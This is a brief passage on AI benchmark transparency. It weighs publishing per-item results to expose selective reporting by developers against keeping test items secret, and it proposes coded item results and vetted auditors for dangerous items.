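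Publishing the result for every item makes other kinds of selection easier to detect. Readers can see, for example, whether a few prompts decide the ranking. But this works only for published tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collects reported results from 35 developers in a common format, so readers can see which benchmarks a developer has no reported results for. They cannot tell whether the developer ran those tests and disliked the scores unless the developer lists every test and every model version it tried.

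Publishing everything conflicts with keeping test items secret, and some unsafe answers contain instructions that could help an attacker. A tester can avoid most of this conflict by publishing each item's result under a code number, along with its task and type of harm, and releasing the wording of harmless items after retiring them. Outsiders could check the averages and standard errors immediately, but they would have to wait for the wording to check whether the judge was right. Only vetted auditors could ever check the judge's decisions on the most dangerous items.
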